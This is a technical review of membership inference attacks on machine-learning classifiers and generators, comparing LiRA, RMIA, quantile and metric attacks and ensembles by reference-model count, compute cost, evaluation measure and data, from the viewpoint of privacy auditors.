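In the second study, RMIA and LiRA performed equally well with 16 reference models. With 64, LiRA was clearly ahead because its TPR had more than doubled while RMIA's barely rose. This is consistent with RMIA's simpler calculation, which needs only an average for each record.

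LiRA also outperformed RMIA in two other comparisons, but they do not show how many reference models it needs to do so. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tried both attacks on language models and chose LiRA, with 128 reference models, for its main experiments because it was more effective. *PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's auditing software, which includes both attacks, and reports a small CIFAR-10 demonstration in which online LiRA had an AUC of 0.61 with seven reference models and RMIA had 0.57 with three.

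The harder disagreement is over results with about 250 reference models. Zarifzadeh and colleagues found RMIA still ahead of LiRA at 0.01% FPR on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, a larger dataset of similar images, where it led by 6.8% to 4.4%. On CIFAR-100 the two were nearly level, at 11.4% and 10.9%. Pollock and colleagues found LiRA far ahead at 0.1% FPR.

Differences in method may explain part of this. An FPR of 0.01% allows two or three false alarms among 25,000 non-members, so a handful of records can change the result. But Zarifzadeh and colleagues averaged over ten target models, and their gaps on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 are larger than chance would easily explain. Pollock and colleagues give no error ranges. For LiRA, they also queried the target model with both each image and its mirrored copy, but they do not mention doing so for RMIA. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, the second query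 raised LiRA's TPR from 5.6% to 7.5%. A similar gain would explain only part of LiRA's lead over RMIA.

The result of Pollock and colleagues deserves weight partly because they invented neither attack, whereas Zarifzadeh and colleagues were testing their own.

### What 256 reference models cost

Carlini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model in six minutes, so training 256 of them one after another would take about 26 hours. Pollock and colleagues report about 21 seconds for each pass through the data on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At 100 passes per model, 256 models would take about 150 hours on one processor. That may be an overestimate, because they timed training with smaller batches than they used for the attack. At the same rate, 64 models would take 37 hours, and the two models for a low-compute RMIA audit would take just over an hour.

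Going from 64 models to 256 therefore takes about 110 extra hours. In the test by Pollock and colleagues, the increase let LiRA identify about 775 more of the 25,000 members. Using more than 256 models may bring no further improvement, since Carlini and colleagues report the same TPR of 8.4% with 1,024 models as with 256.

These are small models. Training each reference model usually takes as much computation as training the target, so if the target takes a week, 256 reference models take almost five years on the same hardware. The auditor can train them in parallel and use them to test every record, but still needs enough computation to train them all. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) calls the need for retraining the main obstacle to using such attacks in routine, large-scale audits.

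Offline LiRA saves some of this work, but researchers disagree on how much weaker it is. Carlini and colleagues found that it caught at most 20% fewer members than the online version at 0.1% FPR. Zarifzadeh and colleagues ran the published code and got an AUC of only 0.55 on CIFAR-10, against 0.72 for online LiRA. Melis and colleagues also found a clear drop, from 0.61 to 0.53. An auditor should not assume that the offline version is nearly as strong.

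Sometimes reference models take little computation to produce. With TabPFN, a new reference "model" is the same model with a different context, so it needs no training. *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference* (Nguyen, Cinà and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation for models that answer questions about images. Developers often adapt such models by training a small set of added weights and leaving the rest fixed. The paper's method does this once on outside data, saves the added weights repeatedly during training, and fits a Gaussian distribution to the saved versions. Each random draw from the distribution gives another reference model.

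With this single training run, they report better results than standard reference-model attacks. But they assume an attacker who cannot train hundreds of reference models, so their results do not show whether the method would beat LiRA with its full set of reference models.

### What is established

The evidence best supports the claim that LiRA catches the most members at very low FPR when the auditor has more than about 128 reference models trained on data that closely match the target's, not that it is always the best attack. In their re-examination of LiRA, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues similarly claim that newer attacks can do better with limited resources but do not outperform LiRA above 128 models. They rely partly on the test by Pollock and colleagues, in which LiRA was already ahead at 64 models, so 128 is a cautious limit and not the measured point at which LiRA takes the lead.

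The data must match because LiRA can fail badly when they do not, even with many reference models. Zarifzadeh and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 models using non-members from a different image source. With 127 reference models, offline LiRA did little better than guessing, while RMIA remained effective. But the reference models and the target need not share any training records. Carlini and colleagues found that LiRA worked just as well when the two training sets came from the same source but did not overlap.

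To refute even this narrower claim, another attack would have to identify more members than LiRA at an FPR of 0.1% or below, with both attacks using the same large set of well-matched reference models and the same number of queries. The advantage would also have to hold across several target models and be reproduced by researchers who did not invent the attack.

The results of Zarifzadeh and colleagues with 254 reference models nearly meet this standard. If an independent team confirmed them, LiRA would no longer count as the dominant attack at 0.01% FPR, at least on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10. For now, LiRA's lead over RMIA is better supported at 0.1% than at 0.01%.

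Even if one attack were reliably the strongest, the others would still be useful. An auditor who has trained 256 reference models for LiRA can reuse them for RMIA and Attack R. In the test by Pollock and colleagues, doing so would have exposed about 180 more members.

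## The case for choosing the attack to fit the data, the model and the purpose

LiRA's lead depends on a large set of well-matched reference models, which many auditors cannot train. With fewer models, the best attack can change from one audit to the next. Chen and colleagues advise auditors to test every applicable attack before choosing one, because the ranking depends on the data, the architecture, the training method and the purpose of the audit.

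This view conflicts with what some researchers say about the attacks they invented. In slides for a 2024 conference, Zarifzadeh and colleagues wrote that RMIA outperformed all earlier attacks on every benchmark dataset and model in the literature. But in Chen and colleagues' tables, RMIA often performs worse than attacks that are years older.

### Changing one thing at a time

Chen and colleagues' baseline is a ResNet-18 (a common image classifier) trained on CIFAR-100, and they change one part of it at a time. They replace the data with CIFAR-10, a 100-class version of ImageNet, or CIFAR-100 with either broader class labels or wrong labels on 10% of the training images. They also try five other architectures, from a four-layer network to ResNet-50 and Swin-T, a small transformer. They change how the model is trained by using DP-SGD, fine-tuning or unlearning.

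The paper tests nine attacks, some in several versions, for a total of 14 versions. Attacks that need reference models get five, trained on data that do not overlap with the target's. The paper reports balanced accuracy for all 14 versions. For seven of them, including LiRA, RMIA, the metric attacks and the quantile attack, it also reports the TPR at 0.1% FPR and the share of non-members that the attack rules out while missing 0.1% of members.

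The table shows how the best attack changes when the auditor can use the true membership labels to set thresholds. Figures are percentages, and the best result in each row is in bold.

| Target model | Measure | LiRA | RMIA | Modified entropy | Quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | TPR at 0.1% FPR | **1.38** | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | TPR at 0.1% FPR | 2.50 | **9.44** | 8.92 | 0.24 |
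| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 with 10% wrong labels | TPR at 0.1% FPR | 3.26 | 7.22 | **9.18** | 0.24 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | TPR at 0.1% FPR | 1.26 | 4.32 | **7.97** | 4.20 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | Balanced accuracy | 74.54 | 72.76 | **82.29** | 81.06 |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 | Balanced accuracy | 59.93 | 65.90 | 58.20 | **72.56** |

**Dataset.** Chen and colleagues do not explain why LiRA leads on CIFAR-10 and RMIA on CIFAR-100, but the signals the two attacks use suggest a reason. The CIFAR-10 model classifies 89% of new images correctly, so it is probably very confident about most members and non-members. LiRA uses log-odds, which still separate a confidence of 99.9% from one of 99.99%. RMIA compares plain probabilities, which are nearly the same in those two cases. The CIFAR-100 model classifies only 62% of new images correctly, so training on an image can raise its probability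 from a low value to almost 100%, a change big enough for RMIA to detect. Having only five reference models also handicaps LiRA more than RMIA.

The 0.00% for RMIA on CIFAR-10 is suspicious. Zarifzadeh and colleagues caught 2.9% of members on that dataset with four reference models, at an FPR ten times lower, and Pollock and colleagues caught 2.6% with two. Tied scores are one possible cause. An RMIA score is the share of comparison records that the target record beats, so many records can share the top score of 1. If more than 0.1% of non-members do, any threshold that keeps the FPR to 0.1% flags no records. LiRA's lead on CIFAR-10 may therefore be partly due to how Chen and colleagues ran RMIA.

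Changing only the labels can also widen one attack's lead over another. On CIFAR-100 with its usual 100 classes, RMIA is barely ahead of modified entropy at 0.1% FPR. When the same images have broader labels, RMIA identifies 2.12% of members and modified entropy 0.50%. Chen and colleagues attribute the general fall in leakage to the shorter list of class probabilities, which gives an attacker less information. But the generalisation gap also shrinks, from 38 to 25 percentage points, so the number of classes may not be the only cause.

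RMIA leads on ResNet-18 and modified entropy leads on ResNet-50. Overfitting cannot explain this difference, because the two models have almost the same generalisation gap. Modified entropy uses only the target model's outputs, and in this test the auditor sets its thresholds with the true labels. RMIA depends on how well its five reference models estimate the difficulty of each image. That estimate would be worse for ResNet-50 if its models vary more between training runs than ResNet-18 models do.

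However, the results do not follow a steady trend with model size. On ResNet-34, which lies between the two, RMIA leads with 9.92% to 7.08%. The procedure trains only one target model per setting and the tables give no error ranges, so some of these reversals may be due to chance. They are weak grounds for a rule such as "use modified entropy on ResNet-50".

The change after fine-tuning is much larger. Modified entropy falls from 82% balanced accuracy to 58%, while the quantile attack falls only from 81% to 73%. The fine-tuned model correctly classifies nearly all its training images and 81% of new ones. Flagging every correctly classified image as a training image would therefore give a balanced accuracy of about 59%. Modified entropy does no better, so the model's confidence seems to add nothing to the attack.

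Chen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning leaves only a faint trace of each record. If so, an attack that uses one threshold per class can easily miss it, because difficulty varies far more between images in a class than training changes it for any one image. The quantile attack instead predicts a threshold for each image, and RMIA, which came second, also adjusts for difficulty.

Two other results limit this explanation. On a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, the quantile attack and LiRA were almost level, at 58.7% and 58.1%. Modified entropy had the highest balanced accuracy on the Swin-T model, even though that model also started from weights trained on ImageNet. Starting from a pretrained model is therefore not enough to defeat the metric attacks. How much the later training changes the model probably matters more.

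A network can usually fit a wrong label only by memorising it, so mislabelled data should make membership easier to infer. With 10% wrong labels, the balanced accuracy of the modified entropy attack rises from 82% to 87%. This attack checks whether the model is confident in the label that came with the record, and high confidence in a wrong label is strong evidence that the model trained on that record. The quantile attack's balanced accuracy falls from 81% to 78%. It predicts an image's threshold from the image's content, which does not show that the label is wrong.

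RMIA's fall from 9.44% to 7.22% at 0.1% FPR is harder to explain. Models that never trained on a wrong label should give it a very low probability, which should push RMIA's ratio up. Whatever the cause, cleaning the labels before an audit may change both the leakage and which attack detects it best.

The best attack on a given model can depend on the performance measure. On the baseline model, modified entropy has the best balanced accuracy and RMIA the best TPR at 0.1% FPR. For a copyright owner who can tolerate missing only 0.1% of members, the metric attacks, including modified entropy, are best again. They correctly rule out 61% of non-members, compared with 48% for RMIA and 2% for LiRA. The quantile attack nearly matches modified entropy on balanced accuracy but identifies only 0.24% of members at 0.1% FPR.

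Chen and colleagues attribute RMIA's uneven results to its ratio, which greatly amplifies the signal from a few memorised records but separates the others less smoothly. RMIA therefore suits an auditor looking for people whose membership an attacker could prove, but it is less suitable for screening a whole collection.

LiRA also detects some members more reliably than others. Xu and Tan (2025), in *Optimizing membership inference attacks against low self-influence samples by distilled shadow models*, found that it tends to miss members with low "self-influence", meaning that training on the record barely changes the model's prediction for it. They measure self-influence as the difference in log-odds between the target model and models trained without the record. This is very close to LiRA's own signal, so the finding is almost true by definition, but it does show which members a LiRA audit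 is likely to miss. Xu and Tan replace LiRA's statistical test with a trained classifier and report finding more of these members.

### Setting thresholds without the true labels

An outside auditor who lacks the true membership labels has to choose thresholds using other data. The next table gives each attack's balanced accuracy with and without the true labels.

| Target model | Modified entropy | Quantile | RMIA | LiRA |
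|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 82.0 → 80.3 | 80.5 → 80.5 | 75.3 → 74.3 | 74.2 → 67.5 |
| Four-layer network, CIFAR-100 | 65.2 → 60.3 | 62.3 → 62.1 | 63.4 → 63.3 | 63.7 → 55.6 |
| Swin-T, CIFAR-100 | 67.9 → 65.0 | 65.2 → 65.2 | 62.4 → 57.2 | 64.1 → 58.3 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 66.2 → 60.6 | 61.2 → 61.0 | 56.5 → 53.6 | 56.2 → 52.8 |
| WideResNet, ImageNet100 | 63.0 → 56.1 | 57.3 → 51.1 | 60.6 → 60.3 | 60.3 → 59.7 |
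| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100, DP-SGD | 68.1 → 64.6 | 66.5 → 65.9 | 64.7 → 63.6 | 50.0 → 54.2 |

Modified entropy leads in all six rows with the true labels. Without them, the quantile attack leads in four rows and RMIA in two. When the labels are missing, the thresholds for modified entropy come from reference models, which may be more or less confident than the target model. The quantile attack avoids this mismatch because it learns its thresholds from the target model.

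Chen and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the quantile attack "consistently" wins in this situation. On ImageNet100 its performance falls almost to the level of guessing, while RMIA's drops very little. On the baseline model and on Swin-T, the quantile attack leads the metric attacks by only about 0.2 percentage points. The table supports the more modest conclusion that an auditor without membership labels should not trust a ranking produced with such labels.

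### Comparing unlearning methods

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen training records from a finished model, for example after a person asks a company to delete their data. Ideally, the model then behaves as if the developer had retrained it from scratch without those records. Researchers often judge unlearning methods with membership inference attacks. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that an attacker wants to succeed on the removed records, while someone evaluating the method hopes that the attack fails. A weak attack therefore makes an unlearning method look good.

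Chen and colleagues first tested whether the attacks could detect a real deletion. They took records used to train the original model, retrained a model without them, and measured how well each attack could tell the two cases apart. Averaged over four deletion scenarios on CIFAR-100, the most accurate attack was a version of BlindMI that models only the non-members. It reached 91%, compared with 86% for modified entropy, 77% for RMIA and 74% for LiRA. The same version had reached only 68% on the ordinary task of separating members from non-members of the baseline model.

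LiRA did best, with 94%, when the deleted records made up a whole class. The metric attacks could not run in that scenario because they need a threshold for each class, and the reference data had no examples of the deleted class.

The second test compared two unlearning methods, SalUn and SFRon. Chen and colleagues tuned each attack on the retrained model and then ran it on both unlearned models. A method counted as better if the attack's accuracy on its model was closer to the accuracy on the retrained model. Under the strongest attacks, SFRon generally looked better for deletions of one class, 5% of the data or 10% of the data, and SalUn for deletions of 50%. But some attacks reversed the result, so a developer's choice between the two methods could depend on the attack.

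This is good evidence that the choice of attack matters, but it doesn't show that all the attacks deserve equal weight. An attack that detects nothing will have about the same accuracy on every model and will make any unlearning method look close to perfect. *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* (Bai, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which weak attacks led researchers to overestimate how much privacy unlearning provides. When attacks disagree about two unlearning methods, the evaluator should first check which attacks can distinguish the original model from the retrained one.

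### Why published comparisons conflict

Niu, Zhu and colleagues reported reversals in attack rankings before Chen and colleagues did. In *Comparing Different Membership Inference Attacks With a Comprehensive Benchmark* (2025), they used a benchmark called MIBench to compare 15 attacks in 588 scenarios, 84 for each of seven datasets. They found 83 pairs of attacks in which each attack beat the other in at least one scenario. The preprint, *SoK* (Niu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), lists these pairs. Fifteen attacks form 105 pairs, so about four in five pairs have no fixed order.

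One of the preprint's examples compares the trained classifier of Shokri and colleagues with a simple attack that flags every record the model classifies correctly as a member. On CIFAR-10, the trained classifier has a slightly larger advantage (TPR minus FPR), 34.5 percentage points against 32.8. On CIFAR-100, the simple attack has the larger advantage, 70.6 points against 58.5. Researchers who tested only one of these datasets would recommend a different attack depending on which one they chose.

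MIBench, a preprint, attributes the conflicts to properties of the test records that most papers neither control nor report. It reviewed the papers behind the 15 attacks and found that none had varied the first or last property in the table below.

| What differed between the two scenarios | Reversals |
|---|---|
| How far apart the model's outputs are on high-confidence and low-confidence records | 34 |
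| How much the distance between the test records and a set of non-members changes when one record moves across | 31 |
| The share of records on which an attack may decline to guess | 16 |
| Whether the distances in the first row follow a normal, uniform or two-valued distribution | 2 |

Several of these effects follow from how the attacks work. BlindMI classifies a record by moving it from one set to the other, so it is especially sensitive to the second property. The third property matters because some attacks skip records they can't classify confidently. On CIFAR-100, a loss threshold beats one such attack, which gives each record a risk score, when 20% of records are skipped, but loses to it when 45% are. Skipping the hard records makes an attack's task easier than classifying every record, and a fair comparison has to allow for this.

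MIBench is less useful for deciding which attack is strongest. Its test sets contain between 500 and 2,000 records, half of them non-members, so a single false alarm is an FPR of at least 0.1%. The benchmark nevertheless reports TPR at 0.01% FPR, which is too low to measure with so few records. MIBench also selects records by the target model's confidence in them. Members tend to get higher confidence, so membership may simply be easier to see in sets where the outputs lie far apart.

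LiRA's results are also strange. In one CIFAR-100 scenario its accuracy is 54%, while the loss threshold reaches 98.5%. Carlini and colleagues measured 83% for LiRA on the same dataset with 256 reference models. The benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a loss threshold is better than LiRA, though it does show convincingly that the choice of test records can reverse a ranking.

### How much depends on the number of reference models

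The same doubt applies to Chen and colleagues' results, because they gave LiRA only five reference models. Earlier comparisons found that LiRA needs somewhere between 16 and 64 to match simpler attacks. On the baseline model, eight of the other 13 attack versions have a higher balanced accuracy than LiRA. A supporter of LiRA would expect this result with so few reference models, and it does not contradict the claim that LiRA performs best with many more.

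Bai and colleagues provide a partial check, because they compared the attacks on fine-tuned models and gave LiRA more reference models. They fine-tuned two image models, pretrained on a large version of ImageNet, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or PatchCamelyon, a set of tissue images in two classes. LiRA was the strongest attack in most settings, and its lead was clearest when there were few training images per class. It improved as the number of reference models grew to 64 and then levelled off. RMIA was less sensitive to the number of reference models but did not overtake LiRA. LiRA also generally beat the quantile attack, which had performed best in Chen and colleagues' fine-tuning test.

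The two studies also used different pretrained models and fine-tuned them differently, so the number of reference models may not explain the whole disagreement. But it is a likely cause, which weakens the advice to use the quantile attack on fine-tuned models. For these models, extra reference models also often take little compute to train. If the developer fine-tunes only the last layer, as in one of the methods Bai and colleagues tested, each reference model needs only a new last layer.

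Even so, Bai and colleagues found one clear exception to LiRA's lead. On PatchCamelyon with many images per class, a white-box method called the inverse Hessian attack did considerably better than LiRA. It uses the model's weights and gradients, and assumes that the attacker knows every training record except the one being tested. Few outsiders could know that much, but a developer auditing its own model does. The best attack therefore depends on what the auditor can access as well as on the number of reference models.

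Some details of an attack also need to fit the model. Querying with mirrored and shifted copies of an image helped Carlini and colleagues attack models trained from scratch, but it made almost no difference when Bai and colleagues tried it on models with only the last layer fine-tuned. Bai and colleagues also found RMIA sensitive to the choice of γ, which Zarifzadeh and colleagues had not. An auditor who switches to an attack that needs less compute may have more settings to get right.

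The best reply to the objection about five reference models is that many auditors have no more than that, so it does not matter to them which attack would win with 256. Chen and colleagues tested the attacks under the conditions these auditors face, with few reference models and no access to the target's training data for building them. RMIA or a metric attack may be the best choice with few reference models, even if LiRA is best with many. The quantile attack needs no reference models, but it does not necessarily save computation. Chen and colleagues left it out of two of their experiments because it took too much.

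The paper's written advice is also less reliable than its measurements. According to the text, the metric attacks perform best on all three measures across datasets and architectures, but in the tables RMIA has the highest TPR at 0.1% FPR on four of the six architectures. The paper also recommends RMIA for work at a low FPR, but on ImageNet100 RMIA identified 0.7% of members, while modified entropy identified 6.4%.

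Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. LiRA's balanced accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 56.2% in one table and 59.2% in another, and several results for DP-SGD differ by two or three percentage points. With DP-SGD, LiRA appears to do better without the true labels than with them, which should not happen if the auditor used the labels to pick the best threshold. These inconsistencies don't change which attack leads on those models, but reversals of a point or two deserve little weight.

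The evidence is therefore stronger for choosing an attack by budget, access and purpose than for choosing it by dataset or architecture. The differences between measures are large and follow from how the attacks work. Some attacks also perform much worse when the auditor has no membership labels. The differences between image datasets or between networks are often small, and they were measured on single target models. Chen and colleagues tested only image classifiers. For other data, an auditor would need a broader comparison such as *TDDBench*, by Zhu, Yang and Lian, which covers 21 methods on 13 image, text and tabular datasets.

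If an auditor tries 14 attacks on the target model and reports only the highest score, chance will tend to inflate that score. The auditor can avoid this by using a reference model, whose members are known, to choose the attack and its settings before testing the target. But the chosen attack may still miss members that the others would identify, which is why Wang and colleagues propose combining attacks instead of choosing one.

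## The case for combining attacks that expose different records

Wang and colleagues object to ranking attacks by how many members they detect. If attack A detects more members than attack B, but B detects some that A misses, an audit that uses only A overlooks those members. The same problem arises with machine unlearning, where one attack may stop detecting a deleted record that another still detects.

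Running an attack only once is also risky, because most attacks involve chance. The attacker splits the outside data at random and trains reference models from random starting weights, so two auditors can run the same attack on the same model with the same data and flag different people. Wang and colleagues recommend running several attacks, each several times, and combining the results.

### Consistency, coverage and stability

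Wang and colleagues measure disagreement by comparing the sets of members that different runs correctly flag. For each pair of runs, they compute the Jaccard index, which is the number of members that both runs flag divided by the number that at least one flags. The index is 1 when the sets are identical and 0 when they share no members. An attack's *consistency* is the average index over all pairs of its runs. Its *coverage* is the set of members that at least one run flags, and its *stability* is the set that every run flags.

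The table shows two imaginary attacks, each run three times on ten members numbered 1 to 10.

| | Attack A | Attack B | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 6, 7, 8 | |
| Run 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 7, 8, 9 | |
| Run 3 | 3, 4, 5 | 4, 8, 9 | |
| Every run (stability) | 3 | 8 | 3, 8 |
| Most runs | 2, 3, 4 | 7, 8, 9 | 2, 3, 4, 7, 8, 9 |
| Any run (coverage) | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 to 9 |

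Runs 1 and 2 of attack A share two of the four members that either run identifies, a ratio of 0.5. The ratio is also 0.5 for runs 2 and 3, and it is 0.2 for runs 1 and 3, so the attack's consistency, the average of the three, is 0.4. Attack B has the same consistency. The two attacks' coverage sets share one of the nine members in either set, a ratio of 0.11, and their stability sets share none.

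### How much the attacks disagree

Wang and colleagues tested seven attacks: the loss threshold, the trained classifiers of Shokri and colleagues, difficulty calibration, LiRA, Attack R, the loss trajectory attack and an attack by Choquette-Choo and colleagues. The last uses only the model's predicted labels and checks how they change when the attacker alters the image slightly. The main target was a ResNet-56 image classifier trained on 15,000 CIFAR-10 images. Another 15,000 images served as non-members, and the attacker had a separate 30,000. Each attack ran six times on this outside data with different random seeds.

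At an FPR of 10%, the average consistency was below 0.4 for every attack except the loss threshold, which involves no randomness. The overlap between different attacks was also low. For most pairs, it was below 0.4 in coverage and below 0.1 in stability. Chen and colleagues say that attacks often exploit "entirely different subsets" of records, which is too strong. LiRA and Attack R, which used the same kind of reference models, overlapped more than most pairs.

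To find out why reruns disagree, Wang and colleagues gave all the reference models the same starting weights. This changed consistency by no more than 0.05, so they conclude that the random splitting and shuffling of the data matter more. In another test, on attacks that use a membership classifier, they kept the reference models fixed and varied only the classifier's training. Consistency rose by just 8% to 12%. Such a small rise suggests that classifier training alone produces much of the disagreement, although they treat it as the lesser cause.

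Attacks also identify different members because they use different signals. Wang and colleagues isolated this effect by comparing three versions of the trained-classifier attack, which used the target model's top output, its top three outputs and all ten, respectively. The versions with three and ten outputs found similar sets of members, because the outputs below the third are usually close to zero. The version with one output found a more distinct set.

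Low overlap does not prove that each attack detects a different kind of leakage, though. An attack that flags 10% of records at random would cover 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%, of the members over six runs. The coverage sets of two such attacks would have an overlap of about 0.31, although neither attack detects any leakage. The reported overlaps of up to 0.4 are not far above this, so much of the coverage at 10% FPR may be due to chance.

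At 0.1% FPR, luck plays a smaller part, and the overlap is even lower. Half of the pairs had a stability overlap below 0.004, and the highest was 0.08. But these sets are tiny. With enough runs, most attacks had fewer than ten members, out of 15,000, that they flagged in every run.

The attacks agreed much better on records that the model had clearly memorised. Wang and colleagues added 300 deliberately mislabelled images to the training data. LiRA and difficulty calibration both found nearly all of these images, and their coverage overlapped by 0.97. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to concern records that leave a weak trace in the model. But the trained classifiers and the label-only attack did worse on the mislabelled images than on ordinary ones, so some attacks miss even the most exposed records.

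### Three ways to combine attacks

Wang and colleagues combined difficulty calibration, Attack R, LiRA and the loss trajectory attack. They chose these four because each became more precise when they counted only records flagged in every run. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run each attack six times, and set every run's threshold to the same FPR.
2. Combine the six runs of each attack. The stability ensemble keeps the records flagged in all six runs, the majority ensemble those flagged in at least four, and the coverage ensemble those flagged in any.
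3. Flag a record if at least one of the four attacks still flags it after step 2.
4. Repeat with 100 different FPRs for the single runs, and measure the TPR and FPR of the finished ensemble each time.

The last column of the earlier table shows the result for the imaginary attacks. The stability ensemble flags two members, the majority ensemble six and the coverage ensemble nine.

The next table gives the share of members caught on ResNet-56 models when the final FPR is 0.1%. The second row uses only the loss trajectory attack, which caught more members than the other three attacks on all three datasets when all six runs had to agree.

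| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single run of any attack | 1.0% | 4.2% | 0.8% |
| Loss trajectory, flagged in all six runs | 2.2% | 10.8% | 1.3% |
| Coverage ensemble | 2.5% | 7.7% | 1.4% |
| Majority ensemble | 5.6% | 20.8% | 1.4% |
| Stability ensemble | 5.0% | 28.0% | 0.9% |

On CIFAR-100, the stability ensemble caught almost seven times as many members as the best single run. On CINIC-10, the best ensembles raised the share of members caught only from 0.8% to 1.4%, and repeating the loss trajectory attack was enough to get nearly all of that gain. The stability ensemble did worse there than the loss trajectory attack alone, because the other three attacks added more false alarms than members.

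Most of the computation goes into reference models. On an Nvidia L40S graphics processor, one run took 580 minutes for LiRA, 540 for Attack R, 17 for the loss trajectory attack and 5 for difficulty calibration. LiRA and Attack R can use the same 20 reference models, which saves 540 minutes per run and cuts the time for six runs of all four attacks from about 114 hours to about 60. Wang and colleagues also found that three runs could catch the same 5% of members on CIFAR-10 as six, with half the computation.

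Six runs of the loss trajectory attack take less than two hours, and repeating the attack identified more than twice as many members as any single run on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This may be the paper's most useful result for an auditor with little computing power.

### False alarms and the size of the gain

A union of attacks includes their false alarms as well as their correct guesses. With 15,000 non-members, a run at 0.1% FPR makes 15 false alarms. If 24 runs each make 15 different ones, their union makes 360, and its FPR is 2.4%. To bring the total back to 15, the auditor would have to raise every threshold until each run averaged less than one false alarm, and each run would then identify fewer members.

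Counting a record as a member when any run flags it adds false alarms, so ensembles must be compared with single attacks at the same final FPR. At 1% FPR per run, the combined runs of several attacks covered about five times as many members as one run did. But when Wang and colleagues held the final FPR at 0.1% on CIFAR-100, six combined runs of the loss trajectory attack caught 3.2% of members, while a single run caught 4.2%. Requiring all six runs to agree removes false alarms, so each run can use a looser threshold.

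The ensemble results in the table are meant to be at equal final FPR, so extra false alarms should not explain the gains. Some of the gains are still hard to believe. If a union of attacks has an FPR of 0.1%, no attack in it can have a higher FPR, and the union cannot catch more members than the sum of what each attack catches. On CIFAR-100, the four attacks in the stability ensemble catch 10.8%, 8.7%, 5.4% and 3.1% of members at 0.1% FPR. These add up to 28.0%, exactly the figure reported for the ensemble. For that figure to be right, the four attacks would have to catch entirely different members while wrongly flagging almost the same non-members.

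On another network, WideResNet-32, the reported figures exceed this limit. The component attacks' rates add up to 1.6% on CIFAR-10 and 6.1% on CIFAR-100, but the paper gives 3.4% and 12.5% for the ensemble. These numbers cannot all be for an FPR of exactly 0.1%. One possible cause is interpolation between measured points on a curve.

A test with mismatched data raises a similar doubt. When the reference models were trained on images from a different source, the four single attacks had AUCs between 0.499 and 0.506, about the same as guessing, but the ensembles had AUCs of about 0.8. If the scores were Gaussian, even 24 independent attacks with an AUC of 0.506 would have a combined AUC of only about 0.53. It is still plausible that combining attacks helps, but other researchers should reproduce the larger gains before an auditor relies on them.

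The comparison also favours the ensembles because they use more computation. Six runs of LiRA use 120 reference models in total, while the single run uses 20. LiRA improves with more models, so a fairer baseline would be one LiRA attack that uses all 120. Wang and colleagues do not report this comparison.

### Combining scores instead of decisions

An auditor can also merge the attacks' scores into one score and set a single threshold on it, so that false alarms do not accumulate across attacks. *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on models that produce synthetic tables of data. The attacker sees only the synthetic records and a separate sample of real ones. The study covered 2,565 combinations of nine kinds of generator, 57 datasets and five random seeds.

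The most successful of the eight attacks had the highest AUC in only 16.2% of cases. Ward and colleagues examined one dataset closely. When each attack flagged the half of the records it scored highest, many pairs of attacks classified 20% to 40% of the records differently. Two unrelated attacks would differ on 50%, so the attacks were related but far from interchangeable.

Ward and colleagues then ranked the eight attacks and three ensembles: an average of the scores, a weighted average and a majority vote. The weighted average had a mean rank by AUC of 3.7 out of 11, compared with 5.5 for the best single attack. But it ranked first in only 6.6% of cases, while the best single attack ranked first in 10.8%. An ensemble is a good choice for someone who does not know which attack will work, but it will often perform worse than the best one. The weights came from the same benchmark, which gives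 the weighted average a slight advantage, although the majority vote used no weights and did almost as well.

The study also supports including weak attacks in some cases. An attack that compares a record's distance from the nearest synthetic record with its distance from the nearest real one had the worst mean rank by AUC, but removing it from the ensembles did more harm on average than removing any other attack except one. This evidence is independent of the image experiments, but it concerns a different kind of model and attacks without LiRA's reference models. The results are also ranks, so they do not show how many additional members an ensemble would identify.

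For classifiers, Niu and colleagues propose a more formal way to merge signals. Their combination tests turn several pieces of evidence, which may be correlated, into one membership score, and a further step sets a threshold that controls the FPR. This keeps more information than a yes-or-no vote, where a record with fairly high scores from all the attacks gets no votes if each score falls just below its threshold.

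### Whether LiRA already finds what the others find

The low overlap between attacks seems to contradict Pollock and colleagues, who found that LiRA alone identified about 93% of the members identified by at least one of LiRA, RMIA and Attack R. If that is generally true, running more attacks adds little. However, the two studies differ in several ways.

| | Wang and colleagues | Pollock and colleagues |
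|---|---|---|
| FPR | Mainly 10%, with some results at 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Reference models for LiRA | 20 | 256 |
| Reference models trained on the target record | None, as described | 128 of the 256 |
| Runs of each attack | Six | One |
| Attacks compared | Seven, including loss trajectory | LiRA, RMIA and Attack R |
| Measure of agreement | Jaccard index | Share of all detected members that LiRA found |
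| Members LiRA caught on CIFAR-10 at 0.1% FPR | 0.5% | 9.7% |

The false positive rate does not explain the conflict. When Wang and colleagues lowered it from 10% to 0.1%, their attacks agreed less with one another, and their results moved further from those of Pollock and colleagues.

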